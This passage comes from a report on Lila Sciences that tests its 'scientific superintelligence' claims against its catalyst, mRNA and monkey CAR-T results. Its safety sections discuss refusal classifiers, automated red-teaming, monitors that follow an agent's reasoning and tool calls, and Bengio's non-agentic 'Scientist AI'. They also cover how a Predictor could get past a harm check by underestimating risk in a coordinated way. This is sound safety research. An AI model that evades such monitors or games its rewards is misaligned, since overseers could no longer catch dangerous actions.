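Lila Sciences' job advertisements describe more specific plans. In *Research Scientist I/II, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences* (2026), posted on 27 January, the company said it was building a safety team to "prepare for risks from scientific superintelligence". The team's initial task was to create and carry out a safety strategy for Lila, which suggests that the company didn't yet have a complete one. Lila also advertised a more senior role, *Senior/ Principal Research Scientist, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical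 Sciences*, which includes testing for known and novel risks from models connected to automated laboratories, and research on restricting scientific capabilities.

Lila Sciences' job advertisement for a *Staff / Principal Engineer, Technical Mitigations Research* describes the planned safeguards, which include classifiers that refuse dangerous requests, automated attacks on Lila's own system to find weaknesses, and monitoring. The advertisement says the work will require safeguards beyond the current state of the art, and lists "oversight of superintelligent scientific systems" as a longer-term research topic.

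The fullest public account comes from David Peinador Veiga, who leads the technical work on Lila's dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause serious harm. In *LILA (David Peinador Veiga)*, a page for the research training programme MATS, he explains why new science is hard to evaluate. An examiner usually compares a model's answer with a known correct one, but no such answer exists for a real discovery. Filters can also fail on new science, because they can screen for known dangerous agents and close variants but may miss a new compound that seems harmless at first. One of his proposals is to detect when a model has moved beyond known science and use this to trigger extra checks.

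He also suggests comparing a monitor that inspects only the final answer with one that follows the agent's reasoning and tool requests. The second kind matters more in a laboratory, where a robot may have done something dangerous before the model gives a final answer. These suggestions are research directions for trainees, who probably won't have access to Lila's internal systems, so they don't show which safeguards Lila already uses.

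Lila doesn't appear to have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do if its models acquired them. On its mission page, Lila mentions "a culture guided by safety", but also asks staff to "work fast" and "put mission before all else". The company may have detailed internal rules, but outsiders can't judge them, and Church himself told the Lifespan Research Institute that being responsible includes being transparent.

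### Scientist AI: explaining without acting

Permissions limit what an AI can do after training, but Bengio, who signed the statement, and his colleagues want to change the training itself. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarizes the design, one part forms theories about observations, and another uses them to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers are.

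*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version. Its central component, the Predictor, receives a question, such as whether a compound damages the liver, and returns a probability. The training data keep "a company claimed that the compound is safe" separate from "the compound is safe", so that the Predictor learns to treat claims as evidence to explain. Developers train it to give the probabilities that its data and starting assumptions justify. They never reward it for what happens after somebody acts on an answer, because that could teach it to choose answers for their effects.

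If the system has to act, the choices are made by separate code that people can audit. The Predictor first estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If that risk is too far above the risk of giving no answer, the system does not answer.

Lila trains its models with rewards, which this design rules out. Lila Sciences' *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* describes a laboratory network "providing real-world training rewards". This doesn't mean that Lila's model is pursuing dangerous goals. A reward for absorbing carbon dioxide is very different from a reward for gaining power, and a model has little scope for scheming in one round of experiments. The worry would grow if Lila rewarded long research programmes in which the model chose many of the steps.

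Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get past the safety check, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The researchers argue that such patterns are rare and that training doesn't reward them. But the proof doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, which is the main worry about biology and chemistry. The design is also unfinished, because the paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no complete algorithm for doing it.

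Scientist AI would also need experiments to learn facts that nobody has recorded. In principle, people could run the experiments and add the results to a later training set as observations to explain rather than scores to maximise. The designers would have to make sure this didn't recreate the feedback loop they want to avoid.

The two approaches could work together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* notes that a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for any agentic system, no matter how its developers built it. At Lila, a Scientist AI could estimate the risk of each experiment before the robots ran it.

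## Do Lila's results justify the word "superintelligence"?

Lila supports the word mainly with three results: catalysts for producing hydrogen, longer-lasting mRNA, and a cell therapy that its scientists tested in monkeys. In the launch post, von Maltzahn also mentioned hundreds of antibodies and other binders, and carbon-capture materials, but gave no data for them.

A good catalyst or drug isn't enough to justify the word "superintelligence", because human scientists discover those too. Lila's 2025 definition requires the AI to beat people at every step of the work, and the September 2026 definition also requires it to work autonomously. So it matters what Lila compared each result with and how much of the work its staff did.

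### Catalysts for green hydrogen

An electrolyser splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. In the acidic type, the oxygen side needs a catalyst that resists severe corrosion, and manufacturers rely almost entirely on iridium and ruthenium, two scarce platinum-group metals. Von Maltzahn told Brodsky in 2025 that Lila's platform had found catalysts without platinum-group metals in four months, and that experts had expected this to take a decade. John Gregoire, who leads Lila's work on autonomous laboratories, said the first iridium-free discovery came within a couple of months of starting the laboratory, according to Latitude Media's *This superintelligence platform just raised 200m in seed funding*. Neither gave the recipes or said how long the catalysts lasted.

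Lila released detailed results in September 2026. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (Jenewein, Habib Zadeh et al., 2026) describes screening 2,942 metal oxides made from combinations of 26 elements. At the reported average of about 240 catalysts a week, this would take around 12 weeks, so von Maltzahn's four months is a plausible timescale. But the best catalysts contain palladium, which is itself a platinum-group metal. The most active catalysts without any platinum-group metal, mostly cobalt with some zirconium, failed in under four hours.

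The best palladium catalyst was durable in tests. Its overpotential, the extra voltage a catalyst needs beyond the theoretical minimum, stayed below 0.5 volts for more than 1,000 hours in sulphuric acid, while plain palladium oxide exceeded that level after about 200. The best palladium catalyst was slightly less efficient than ruthenium oxide at the start, at 0.45 volts against 0.41, but the ruthenium film began to peel off after 615 hours. The tests used thin films at room temperature, carrying roughly a hundredth of the current per unit area that a commercial electrolyser typically does. Industrial catalysts also need to last for thousands of hours.

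All the authors work for Lila. They posted code and data for the main figures, so outsiders can check the analysis. To check the discovery itself, another laboratory would have to make the films and run them for six weeks, and it is early to expect that for a paper less than three months old.

These may not be the catalysts that von Maltzahn described in 2025. According to the show notes for the July 2026 interview that StationLM transcribed, an expert called some suggestions for platinum-group-free catalysts stupid, but they turned out to be the best performers Lila had made. If the platinum-group-free catalysts are both highly active and long-lasting, they would be a bigger discovery than the palladium ones, but Lila doesn't appear to have published measurements that show this.

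The claimed cost advantage may also have grown. In March 2025 von Maltzahn wrote only that the catalysts cost "a fraction" of what commercial ones do. Mentat's *The catalyst claim that grew in transit* reports that he called them 1,000 times cheaper than platinum that April, and that a year later the figure had become 10,000 without any new data. Mentat is an anonymous site, so this is a weak source. Jenewein and colleagues make a more modest economic case, writing that the cost of hydrogen often depends more on a catalyst's efficiency and lifetime than on its precious metal content, and that palladium would ease the supply problem without eliminating it.

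### Longer-lasting mRNA

An mRNA medicine gives cells the instructions for making a protein, but enzymes destroy the mRNA within minutes to hours. According to Lila Sciences' *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026), the company has designed, made and tested more than 950,000 mRNA sequences in living cells. Its best result is for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. Cells with Lila's mRNA made as much erythropoietin on day 15 as cells with a benchmark mRNA made on day 2. Lila's designs for five other proteins also had longer half-lives than the benchmarks in a line of human liver cells.

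Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who has invested in Lila, wrote in his newsletter Metatrends in April 2026 that expression lasted 15 days rather than 1.5, and called this a tenfold improvement. Lila's later figures don't establish a single multiple, because the multiple depends on how output declines over time. If both versions start at the same level and decline at constant rates, the half-life of Lila's version is 7.5 times as long as the benchmark's. If Lila's version starts twice as high and the benchmark's output halves every day, the half-life is only five times as long. Either would be a large gain, provided it also occurs in patients.

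The comparison is with the best published sequences. Lila acknowledges that drug companies may have better ones they haven't disclosed, and that nobody has independently peer-reviewed its mRNA data. It is therefore unclear whether Lila has beaten the best human work or only the best published work.

The AI does much of the design. A scientist types in a goal, such as an extremely stable molecule, and the model retrieves relevant sequences and designs candidates. It optimises the protein-coding part together with the regions on either side, which affect how readily cells read the message and how quickly they destroy it. The laboratory then makes and tests the top candidates.

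It isn't clear how much of the success comes from the model's judgement and how much from making 950,000 attempts. Lila could find out by giving human designers, or a simple search program, the same number of tests. This matters because the language model in *The Little Scientist* did just as well without hypotheses as with them. If the simple program matched Lila's model, Lila's results would still be valuable, but they would be evidence of superhuman scale rather than superhuman intelligence.

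### A CAR-T therapy in monkeys

In conventional CAR-T therapy, doctors remove a patient's T cells, engineer them to attack specific cells, and return them. An "in vivo" version instead sends mRNA instructions to T cells inside the body. Lila's version targets B cells, the immune cells that become cancerous in some leukaemias and lymphomas.

Lila reports that B cells in its monkeys fell to nearly zero by day 4. According to the article's text, they stayed there through day 14, but according to the chart description, they were back to 45% of their starting level by then. With the benchmark therapy, they had rebounded to 146%, so Lila's therapy did better even if the 45% figure is right. The article doesn't give the number of monkeys, and removing B cells for two weeks is far from treating cancer. The team presented the work at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy,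 so specialists have had some chance to question it, though a talk gives them less to check than a full paper would.

Speed and cost are a large part of Lila's claim. Three scientists, none of whom had worked on CAR-T before, designed their first candidates within two weeks and had monkey data in under six months. Lila estimates that the work cost a tenth as much as conventional research would have. The six months don't include the time Lila had already spent learning to make stable mRNA, which was the main ingredient.

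Diamandis went further, comparing Lila's $3 million and 300,000 design variants with a rival's $2.1 billion and 13 variants. The rival seems to be Capstan Therapeutics, since the notes to the July interview say the drug company AbbVie bought it for $2.1 billion. But that is the price a buyer paid for a whole company, including its technology and prospects, while Lila spent its $3 million on one project. Mentat's *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand* adds that Capstan's main drug was already in clinical trials, for autoimmune disease rather than cancer. A fair comparison would look at how much each company spent on research to reach the same stage.

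The project is good evidence that Lila's platform lets people work outside their expertise, but weaker evidence that the AI surpasses them. Von Maltzahn proposed the idea to his staff over a holiday weekend in 2025, and Lila credits the three scientists with designing the mRNA, packaging it in nanoparticles and moving it through cell and animal tests. The article doesn't separate their decisions from the model's.

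### How much people still do

*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes Lila's AI agents as "driving every part of the scientific method". In a paper from the same month, Jenewein and colleagues call their catalyst system "human-supervised". That paper gives the most detailed account of who does what.

Statistical models predict how active and stable an untested catalyst will be, and a search program uses the predictions to rank candidates. A language model decides whether the next round should explore unfamiliar materials or improve on known ones, picks among the top candidates and explains its choice. Robots do most of the laboratory work, but staff move samples between stations and start the instruments. A batch of 48 catalysts takes at least 22 hours, and the manual work takes less than a tenth of the total, or about two hours for the fastest batches.

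That handling is weak evidence about the AI's intelligence. Lila leaves people to do steps that aren't worth automating, according to the July show notes, and it could presumably buy more robots. The other human contributions matter more. Staff reviewed the system's proposals, particularly when approving candidates at an early stage. Gregoire and Gómez-Bombarelli conceived the project, and the paper credits its human authors with designing the research.

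People also seem to have done much of the difficult interpretation. The best catalyst is nominally a mixture of palladium, indium and manganese, but the screening instrument overestimated the indium and manganese. A more exact analysis by an outside company found that palladium made up 99.91% of the metal atoms. The researchers think the traces of the other two metals help the material form a needle-like structure that resists corrosion. They say they need further controls, because the films differed in crystal structure before the test began. Interpreting odd measurements and judging which explanation the evidence can support are part of the scientific method, and the paper doesn't show the AI doing either better than people.

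It also doesn't directly compare people with the AI at any other step. Its benchmarks compare the system with other algorithms. The ten-year forecast by unnamed experts offers some comparison with people, but it is a poor substitute for having a human team try to solve the same problem. The published evidence therefore doesn't meet the "every step" definition, though it shows a high degree of automation.

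### Has science had its Deep Blue moment?

The comparison with Deep Blue's chess victory, which Lila Sciences posted on its site on 26 April 2026, seems to have come from Diamandis. His newsletter of the same date has the same title and opening, but continues into a long article in which he discloses that he is an investor in Lila. Lila's version has only the opening, with no author or disclosure. Lila published the phrase "superhuman speed and scale" as a description of its own work, but an investor probably wrote it. HackerNoon's *AI startup Lila Sciences raises $350 million Series A* also lists a group of investors from Diamandis's Abundance membership programme among Lila's backers.

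Lila's system could compete against human scientists in a match like Deep Blue's. Independent judges might choose a problem, such as developing a catalyst for acidic electrolysers without platinum-group metals, and give Lila's system and several leading human teams a year to solve it. An independent laboratory would test unlabelled samples, and the catalyst that lasted longest at a fixed current and voltage would win.

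The rules would determine what a victory meant. If each side had the same budget, Lila could win by running far more experiments, which would show superhuman speed and scale. If each side could run only 100 experiments, Lila would have to win by choosing better ones. The organisers would also have to decide whether the human teams could use AI, and whether anybody at Lila could overrule the system. Even then, one match would cover only one problem, chosen by somebody else. Testing whether AI asks better questions than scientists do would take much longer, because a question's importance may not be clear for years.

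Diamandis also writes that Lila reports "Move 37 moments" in every field. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a 37th move that baffled experts, who later admired it. The palladium catalysts are a reasonable candidate for such a moment, because chemists regarded palladium oxide as fairly inactive. When Lila's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to suggest materials without their search system, it didn't reliably reach palladium within 50 attempts.

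Random search could also find palladium. The researchers simulated the laboratory with a model trained on their finished data and counted how many combinations of elements each method had to try before it had a 90% chance of choosing one with palladium. Lila's system needed 11, a simpler exploratory method needed 10, and random search needed 18. Palladium was surprising to anyone relying on the literature, but finding it mainly required trying unpromising materials. What the system did next is better evidence of skill, since it improved the balance between activity and stability faster than any of the alternatives.

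### The defence, and the critics

Lila's defenders could say that the word describes a goal, so nobody should expect today's results to meet it. *The convergent laboratory* supports this reading because it predicts that superintelligence "will emerge" once AI and laboratories are fully integrated. The results also come from several fields, which is some evidence that the approach is general. Lila may also have better evidence than it has released, since a competitor could copy a catalyst recipe or an mRNA sequence from a paper.

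This is a reasonable defence of the ambition, but a weaker defence of using the same phrase for a product Lila already sells. The evidence of breadth is also limited, because the statistical models in the catalyst paper learned only from catalyst data. Lila has shown that it can apply similar methods in different fields, which is easier than building one system that reasons well in all of them. Lila could keep its recipe secret by sending unlabelled samples to an outside laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only their performance.

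Few critics seem to have challenged the term itself. Most of the criticism concerns automated science in general, or particular results. Thomas Wolf doubts that current AI can ask revolutionary questions, which would apply to Lila whatever it called its goal. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether Lila and its rivals believe that a lack of data is holding them back, since they advertise so many jobs for machine learning engineers relative to experimentalists. David Rotman of MIT Technology Review is more hopeful. MIT News quotes him as writing that such companies could, "if they succeed", cut the time for discovering materials from decades to a few years. These views don't settle whether "superintelligence" is the right word, since a person could think that automated laboratories will transform chemistry and still find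 the name premature.

### What Amazon is paying for

Amazon's commitment of up to $100 million shows demand for Lila's platform, but not that the AI is better than Amazon's own scientists. The programme, Discovery Labs, may produce better evidence later. Newsroom America reports that a material will count as a discovery only once it works in practice, not just in laboratory measurements. A coolant, for example, would have to stay stable at the scale of a full data centre. Meeting this standard would show that Lila can help find useful materials, but not which decisions the AI made or how a human team would have done with the same money. Outsiders may also see little of the data, because Amazon will own all the findings and intellectual property, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破*, 2026).
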